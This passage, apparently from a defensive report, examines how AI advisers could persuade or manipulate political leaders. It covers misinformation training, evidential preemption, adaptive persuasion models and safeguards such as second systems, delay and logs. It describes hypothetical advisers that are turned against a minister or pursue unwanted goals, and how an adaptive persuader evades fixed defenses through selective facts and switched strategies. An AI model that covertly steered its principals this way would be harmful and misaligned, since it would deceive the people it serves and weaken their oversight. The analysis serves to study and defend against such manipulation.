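Warnings about misinformation in general can have a similar drawback. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested three common measures (fact-checks, tips for spotting bad news reporting, and news coverage of misinformation) on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each measure had a standard version and a version the researchers hoped would do less damage. Participants read two posts on an imitation Facebook page,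 then judged the accuracy of several true and false claims.

In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six reduced belief in true ones. A fact-check that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true claims. Belief in both fell by nearly the same amount when people saw news coverage that described misinformation but left out how rare it is. Tips on spotting biased news made people more sceptical of true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. In Poland, four versions again increased scepticism about true claims, while in Hong Kong no effect was significant.

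Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment by subtracting the ratings of false claims from those of true ones. Only the fact-checks in the United States improved it, and one type of news coverage in Poland made it worse. Higham and colleagues have criticised such difference scores, so these results are less certain than the fall in belief in true claims. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the added scepticism had disappeared.

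The study did not test inoculation. Hoes (2026) does discuss prebunking, alongside fact-checks and media literacy tips, in *The Cure Worse Than the Disease*, a talk on the side effects of measures against misinformation. The evidence for games and videos is more favourable. The pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues found better discernment and no general increase in suspicion. The students Sagarin tested also became more resistant to fake authorities in advertisements without losing trust in genuine ones.

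The lessons differed in what they gave people to look for, which may explain these results. Sagarin's rule for checking an authority's credentials separated the good advertisements from the bad ones in the test. In many experiments with videos and games, the unreliable posts used a technique from the lesson and the reliable ones did not, so looking for the technique also gave the right answer. Someone who has just read that fake news is everywhere has nothing comparable to check and can only lower their trust in everything. The party warning pointed people to the source, but the chatbot was the source of every argument in the conversation, including the sound ones.

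If this explanation is right, people trained to be selective will become indiscriminate when the sign they learned to look for stops separating good from bad. That seems to have happened to the students who read about ChatGPT's errors and then rejected more of its correct solutions. The explanation is still a conjecture, because no experiment appears to have taught the same lesson while varying how reliably the sign separated good from bad.

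### Leaders who warn against their critics

Political and religious leaders warned their followers about what outsiders would say long before chatbots existed. The philosopher Endre Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, uses the title term for one form of this warning, in which a speaker makes a claim and adds that the listener will later meet evidence that seems to contradict it, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015, the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the cost of doing business.

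Begby argues that followers may be reasoning properly when they dismiss an objection on the word of someone they trust. If they have good grounds to believe what that person says about a subject, they normally also have grounds to trust that person's assessment of the evidence on it, so they should believe the claim that an objection has no force.

Suppose a woman thinks that 70% of her leader's claims of a certain kind are true, and that experts object to 20% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Out of 100 such claims, she would expect experts to object to 14 true ones and 18 false ones, so an objection should lower her estimate that a claim is true from 70% to 14 in 32, or 44%. Now her leader tells her that these experts attack 90% of the group's claims, whether true or false. If she believes him, she expects objections to 63 true claims and 27 false ones, so an objection leaves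 her estimate at 70%.

The objection may even strengthen her trust in the leader, because the leader predicted it. Nguyen says in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that this is part of what makes an echo chamber so hard to leave. He defines an echo chamber as a community that gives its members much more trust than outsiders, and whose core beliefs include reasons for distrusting outsiders. Members of an epistemic bubble, by contrast, just haven't heard the other side. Hearing it can burst a bubble, but it can reinforce an echo chamber. Nguyen writes that Begby's mechanism works as "a kind of epistemic inoculation". As in McGuire's procedure, a trusted person describes an attack in advance so that it will have less effect.

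Butzer thinks Begby overstates the warning's effect. If a stranger tells you that it is two o'clock but that other people will say four, you should immediately become less sure that it is two. News that others disagree is already evidence, so a rational listener takes it into account on hearing the warning, before meeting the critics. On this view, a warning persuades only listeners who already have good reason to trust the speaker more than the critics, and they would have dismissed the critics without any warning.

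The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a related objection. In his example, two equally good experts would each warn you against the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. Kelly argued that it would be absurd for your final belief to depend on the coin toss. Begby accepted this, but replied that you still have reason to heed the first expert's warning when you know that expert well and know nothing about the second.

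Butzer seems right that the disagreement should count from the start. But followers who trust their leader for good reasons still cannot tell from this argument when that trust has become misplaced. A minister is in much the same position as the listener in Begby's reply. He has two years of experience with his AI adviser and may have none with the outside economist who will criticise its plan. The adviser could warn him beforehand that economists of her school always object to reforms like this one, and her objections would then seem to confirm the warning.

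### What separates this from inoculation

The most important difference between a good inoculation message and a cult leader's warning is that the first is true and the second is false. But the follower cannot use this as a test, because both look true to someone who trusts the speaker. Distrust that is disastrous in some places can also be right in others. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around him were untrustworthy and hostile to the truth.

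*From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby, 2022) goes further and argues that where deception is systematic, relying on a circle of like-minded people may be the best available defense. Begby adds that when a group has repeatedly disagreed with you on other issues, it can be reasonable to treat its disagreement on a new question as a sign that you are right. This looks dangerous for a head of government, since the leader whose reliability is in question is also the one who judged the group wrong on the earlier issues. Simion's *Resistance to Evidence* defends a stricter standard, under which people have a duty to form beliefs on available evidence that nothing else has defeated, and failing to do so is a malfunction. The two views may be closer than they sound, because Begby's point is that a trusted warning can appear to defeat evidence before that evidence arrives.

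A more usable test is whether the warning includes a rebuttal of the argument or only discredits the person who makes it. The students in McGuire's experiments read a rebuttal of each objection and could judge it for themselves. Begby observes that a speaker using evidential preemption doesn't need to rebut anything and only has to mention that others believe something else. By this test, the party warning resembles preemption more than inoculation, because it didn't rebut anything the chatbot would say about trade or taxes.

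The test is not decisive. Inoculation presents a weakened form of the opposing argument, and a dishonest trainer could choose a feeble version, refute it and leave people convinced that they have heard the best case against their view. A warning about a source can also be justified. MI5 warned about Christine Lee without rebutting her arguments, and rebutting them would have made little sense because the danger lay in her purpose.

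It also helps to ask what would show that the warning was wrong. Nguyen discusses Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer took a rifle there to investigate, found no children and gave himself up. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread decided that he was a paid actor, and treated a search that should have refuted the theory as further proof of it. By contrast, an auditor could check a disclosure that quotes a campaign chatbot's instructions by comparing it with the instructions on the server. A minister warned that his officials will lie to him about a reform could ask the person warning him what the officials would say if they were honest. If the answer is "the same thing", their objections can never count for or against the reform, and he should ask for evidence about the officials themselves.

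Roozenbeek, van der Linden and their colleagues, who develop prebunking, answer the comparison with indoctrination by saying that their videos teach techniques and make no claims about which facts are true. People of any party can therefore apply the lesson to their own side as well as to their opponents. The researchers can also cite the pooled result that training improved discernment, because training that only closed people's minds would have increased suspicion instead.

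This answer works well for technique-based training at its best, but less well for prebunking specific claims, which tells people what is true and so depends on the trainer being right. People may also apply a neutral lesson unevenly. A president who has learned to recognise scapegoating could notice it mainly in his critics, and an honest report that blames his ministry for a failure could look like scapegoating to him.

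### How the share of sound arguments decides the outcome

Suppose a leader rejects 60% of the manipulative arguments he hears and 20% of the sound ones. After a training course, he rejects 80% and 40%. The course sounds like a success if its organisers report only the increase for manipulative arguments. In terms of signal detection, it has made him more likely to reject arguments of both kinds but no better at telling them apart.

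Whether he now makes fewer mistakes depends on what he hears. A mistake here means accepting a manipulative argument or rejecting a sound one. For every 100 arguments, the totals are:

| Sound arguments among 100 | Mistakes before training | Mistakes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 accepted + 4 rejected = 36 | 16 accepted + 8 rejected = 24 |
| 50 | 20 accepted + 10 rejected = 30 | 10 accepted + 20 rejected = 30 |
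| 80 | 8 accepted + 16 rejected = 24 | 4 accepted + 32 rejected = 36 |
| 95 | 2 accepted + 19 rejected = 21 | 1 accepted + 38 rejected = 39 |

The training helps a leader if more than half of what they hear is manipulation, and does harm if less than half is. Hoes and colleagues make the same point about the public. Most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small rise in general scepticism could do more harm than the fall in false beliefs does good. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes called for teaching people to be critical without leading them to dismiss reliable sources.

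The table treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If accepting a manipulative argument does k times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, and s is the share of sound arguments, the training is worthwhile when

s < k / (k + 1)

If 80% of the arguments a person hears are sound, k must be greater than 4 for the training to help, and if 95% are sound, k must be greater than 19. A leader deciding whether to launch missiles might well judge k to be that high, because he cannot undo a launch, while a sound argument for waiting will probably come up again. For a health minister in an epidemic, rejecting a sound warning could lead to more deaths than accepting a manipulative argument, and k would then be below 1. In that case, the training would harm him even if he heard slightly more manipulative arguments than sound ones.

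A leader also hears from many sources. Perhaps 20% of a hostile negotiator's arguments are sound, compared with 95% of those from his own statistical office. Being stricter would help him with the negotiator, but out of every 100 arguments from the office, he would reject 19 more sound ones to avoid one bad one. He would do better to be strict with the negotiator and open with the office, provided he has judged both correctly. An AI adviser is harder to classify, because it might mislead him on only one subject.

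A trainee is likely to think the course worked when it did not. If 80 of the 100 arguments he hears are sound, he might accept 72 before the training, of which 64 (89%) are sound, and 52 afterwards, of which 48 (92%) are sound. When he looks back at the advice he followed, he sees that a smaller share of it was bad. He may never find out that he also rejected 16 more sound arguments than he would have before the training.

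## Protecting leaders from an AI that persists and adapts

In the examples so far, someone had turned the minister's adviser against him, or the adviser had acquired an unwanted goal. Some writers on AI safety think a system that does exactly what a powerful person asks could also lead him astray.

### Corrupted values and an obedient AI

The computer engineer Wei Dai made this argument in 2018, starting from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on pictures unlike its training data, and an attacker can search for small changes that make it fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. People develop their sense of right and wrong in familiar situations, and in very unfamiliar ones their judgments may be close to random.

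Suppose a president asks an AI system to help him decide what limits to put on a new surveillance technology. If his approval is the system's only measure of success, it will in effect search for arguments that he finds convincing, and it may find one that is wrong but that he can't resist. This could happen without anyone intending it, and making the system more obedient would not prevent it.

Dai thought that deliberate manipulation would be easier still, because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new view. A defensive system has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Leaders who shut out all outside arguments could not correct their own mistakes. That would matter a great deal to a leader who thinks he may be wrong about morality, but not to a fanatic.

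Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, described in 2021 how the necessary trust might develop. An assistant answers everyday questions well when the user can check, so the user starts to rely on it for questions they can't check and lets it filter their news. Developers could cause this by accident, because asking people whether an explanation convinced them is much cheaper than paying experts to check whether it is correct. Barnes guessed that this threat was about a tenth as large as the more familiar threat of AI systems pursuing their own goals. She also doubted that strangers could easily manipulate people in short encounters, since evolution should have made people wary of that.

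Other researchers objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when a conclusion looks wrong. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can also go wrong for a long time, and offered Nazism and cults as possible examples. A harder objection is that if a person's values are the standard, it is unclear what it would mean for those values to be mistaken. A public official can partly avoid this problem because his aims came from voters or a superior. If he drops one of them for reasons he would have rejected a year earlier, that matters whether or not there is a moral truth.

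Other doubts concern how well AI persuades people in practice. Simon argues that established views are especially hard to shift. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the price of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but modest saving for a campaign. He also notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference in the large British experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

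These are good reasons to doubt that one conversation will change what a voter does months later. They apply less to a head of government who uses the same system every day, because each conversation comes before the effect of the last one has faded. A persuader could also learn far more from two years of his correspondence than from his age and party.

### Politicians as subjects

No published experiment appears to have exposed serving ministers to an AI persuader, so the evidence comes from studies of how politicians decide. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) compared incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with other citizens on a set of decision tasks. In one task, participants voted on whether to extend a small-loan program. The politicians were more inclined than citizens to persist with something because of what had already been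 spent on it, and to keep a policy presented as the status quo. The wording of a choice also strongly affected the risks they would take.

Leaders who cling to existing policy are hard to talk out of it, which can protect them from AI persuasion. But an AI adviser that drafts their options could present its own proposal as a continuation of current policy, or describe a risk in whichever terms favour that proposal, without stating anything false.

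Politicians also misread evidence that contradicts their views. In a 2014 experiment, 889 Danish city councillors compared satisfaction figures for a public and a private provider of elderly care. Councillors had an estimated 92% chance of picking the better provider when the figures most strongly supported their opinion of private provision, and a 57% chance when the figures most strongly contradicted it. Ordinary Danes showed a similar bias.

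An experiment with 232 local officials in the United States was more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports that officials' support for a policy rose by about one point on a seven-point scale when they read strong evidence, from several large studies, and hardly changed when they read weak evidence. But strong evidence raised support for both rent control and stand-your-ground laws, and the messages appear to have been written in favour of each policy. An AI persuader with access to the research literature could probably find good studies for many of the positions it might be told to argue.

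### Leaders who already consult chatbots

Several leaders have described using AI in their work. In 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for "a second opinion", asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. According to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, his office said he never entered sensitive information. A critic replied that a competent analyst could piece together the government's strategy from small clues.

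Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, uses AI to summarise articles, prepare simple presentations and alert him to certain events, according to Європейська правда's *Прем’єр Естонії розповів, що використовує ШІ у своїй роботі* (2026). He said its answers can be smooth but inaccurate, so people need to check them. Checking a summary catches wrong statements, but it doesn't reveal events that the AI failed to flag. Relying on AI for summaries and alerts is an early form of the filtering that Barnes described.

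South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In 2026 he published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend Cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, also consulted Gemini and got a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify their attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) contrasts Lee with President Trump, who said he used AI but did not want to say how. The article also reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives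 to learn about Medicare and Medicaid.

Other politicians avoid chatbots at work. In Britain, a freedom of information request showed that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used them for ministerial business, although Kendall's predecessor had asked ChatGPT for policy advice (Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026)).

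This shows that some leaders already bring policy questions to commercial systems, often in private, but none of it is evidence that a chatbot has manipulated a leader.

### How a persuader gets around a fixed defense

An adaptive persuader can keep changing its approach after a training course ends. It can switch arguments, as it did with the official who had prepared three answers. If it has information about which manipulation techniques the course covered, it can avoid them while losing little persuasive power, since factual argument was the most effective approach in the British experiments.

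Selective use of true facts is the hardest tactic to train against. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives it as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Ordinary chatbots already choose arguments selectively. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people talked with a chatbot about decisions drawn from a set of 30. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. A persuader could select arguments in the same way to favour its own position.

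Researchers have begun to train models to adapt, although only against simulated people. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a language model tries to persuade another language model that plays a person with a hidden psychological profile, including a particular type of resistance. The persuader has to infer this type from the conversation alone. The simulated targets resist more when the persuader gives orders or repeats itself. A strategy used more than twice without progress never works on them again, so the persuader has to switch strategies to succeed.

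The researchers scored each turn by whether it brought the target closer to agreement. For the untrained persuader, 36.1% of turns were setbacks, the highest share of any model tested, and the share was at least 15% for every model. This suggests training can teach a model to make fewer such mistakes. It is poor evidence about people, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the targets resisted.

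No published experiment appears to have trained people to resist persuasion, told the persuader what the training covered, and let it adapt over several conversations. The claim that fixed defenses fail against such a persuader is therefore an inference from separate findings, including McGuire's result that rebuttals gave no protection when new arguments followed immediately. The inference seems strong, but nobody knows how quickly people would lose their protection.

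### A model of repeated conversations

Let p be the share of the remaining gap between a person's view and the persuader's that one conversation closes. After n conversations, the share closed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average British shift of 9.4 points is about 18% of the gap for someone who starts 52 points from the persuader's position. If each conversation closes that share of the remaining gap (p = 18%), half the gap is closed after ln 0.5 / ln 0.82 conversations, or about 3.5. If training halves p to 9%, as the best warnings roughly did for a single conversation, closing half the gap takes about 7.3 conversations. For an official who consults the system every working day, the training delays that shift by about four working days.

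The model assumes that people never drift back towards their old view. It also assumes no diminishing returns: each conversation moves a person fewer points as the gap shrinks, but the persuader never runs out of good arguments. To add recovery, let r be the share of the accumulated shift that survives until the next conversation. The share closed, measured just after a conversation, then levels off at

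p / (1 − r(1 − p))

As in the earlier illustration, the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives an r of about 0.80 for weekly conversations and about 0.955 for conversations on 20 working days a month.

| Assumption | Untrained (p = 18%) | Trained (p = 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery, no diminishing returns | Half closed after 3.5 conversations, eventually all | Half closed after 7.3, eventually all |
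| Recovery, weekly conversations | Levels off at 52% | Levels off at 33% |
| Recovery, conversations every working day | Levels off at 83% | Levels off at 69% |
| No recovery, each conversation a fifth less effective than the last | Levels off at 61% | Levels off at 37% |

Recovery and diminishing returns both make training more valuable. In the simple model, training only delays the outcome, but in the other rows it permanently limits how far the person moves. With weekly conversations and recovery, the trained person never gets halfway. Frequency matters more than training, since an untrained person who talks to the system weekly ends up closer to his original view than a trained person who talks to it daily.

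Training protects the official for less time if the persuader adapts. Suppose there is no recovery and the persuader needs three conversations to find a way around the training, after which p returns to 18%. The persuader closes half the gap after about 5.1 conversations, so the training delays that point by less than two days.

All these figures depend on a survival rate measured after one conversation between strangers. A view that someone has heard defended fifty times may fade more slowly. The model also leaves out everyone else the official talks to, and the safeguards below depend on those people.

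### Safeguards that do not rely on one mind

An independent adviser can supply the facts that a persuader left out. The economist Sheheryar Banuri and colleagues reported in 2019 that discussion with peers reduced confirmation bias among policy experts in international organisations. Nobody was trying to mislead those experts, so the study is only indirect evidence. The adviser needs access to the same documents as the leader and must not get briefings from the same AI.

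A second AI system from another supplier is cheaper and always available. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to change people's attitudes to their eating habits. In some conditions, it also tried to persuade a second AI. When the second AI chatted with participants first and then resisted persuasion, their attitudes changed less than when they faced the persuader alone. When it chatted with them first and was then persuaded, their attitudes changed more than when it resisted, but not significantly more than when they faced the persuader alone. A second system may therefore help only if the first cannot persuade it. It would be safer to ask it the question before showing it the first system's answer.

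Two systems that flatter the user will agree with each other, even if different companies built them. Lee and Na got conflicting answers from one product, apparently because they asked different questions. A leader who wants a real check could have someone else write the question without mentioning the leader's preferred answer. No experiment appears to have tested whether consulting a second supplier's model protects decision-makers.

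Delay has better support, because persuasion fades. If a leader stopped talking to the system, waiting a month would remove about 60% of the effect of one conversation. At the same rate, waiting overnight would remove about 3%, so a short delay helps mainly by giving other people time to object. A long delay could make things worse if the conversations continue, and it is impossible in some emergencies. No trial appears to have tested a compulsory delay against an AI persuader.

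A leader can also keep a written record of his reasons, as the official with the rule on human authorisation might. The evidence for this comes from McGuire's students, who got their reasons from the experimenter. No one appears to have tested a leader's own notes. Having to give reasons could also strengthen a leader's bias. In the Danish research, councillors who had to justify their reading of the figures put in more effort but relied more on their existing attitudes, whereas ordinary citizens became less biased. Politicians may treat a demand for reasons as a demand for consistency. A private note might avoid some of that pressure, particularly if it also records what evidence would change the leader's mind.

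The model most directly supports limiting a leader's private contact with the AI, because having fewer conversations protects the leader more than training does. The closest real-world evidence comes from hospitals that restricted drug representatives' visits, where prescriptions of promoted drugs fell modestly. An office could also replace some conversations with written briefings. Written messages were less persuasive than conversation in the British experiments, so this might reduce the effect of each contact by around 30%. But the leader would lose the chance to ask questions, which is much of what makes the system useful.

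Another possibility is to let a leader talk to the system freely but not secretly. Lee published his answer, so an opponent could test it during the same dispute, which nobody can do with Trump's conversations. Most government business is too sensitive to publish, but a few colleagues with security clearance could read the logs, much as a security office reads reports of foreign contacts.

Restricting only a leader's own use of AI would leave a gap. Kendall and Narayan do not use chatbots for ministerial business, but a government spokesperson told Tech.eu that a range of AI tools support the work they direct. An argument from such a tool could reach a minister in a memo from a trusted official. Staff could mark which parts of a briefing came from which system. Such labels have not made people harder to persuade, but they would let someone notice that several apparently separate recommendations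 came from the same system.
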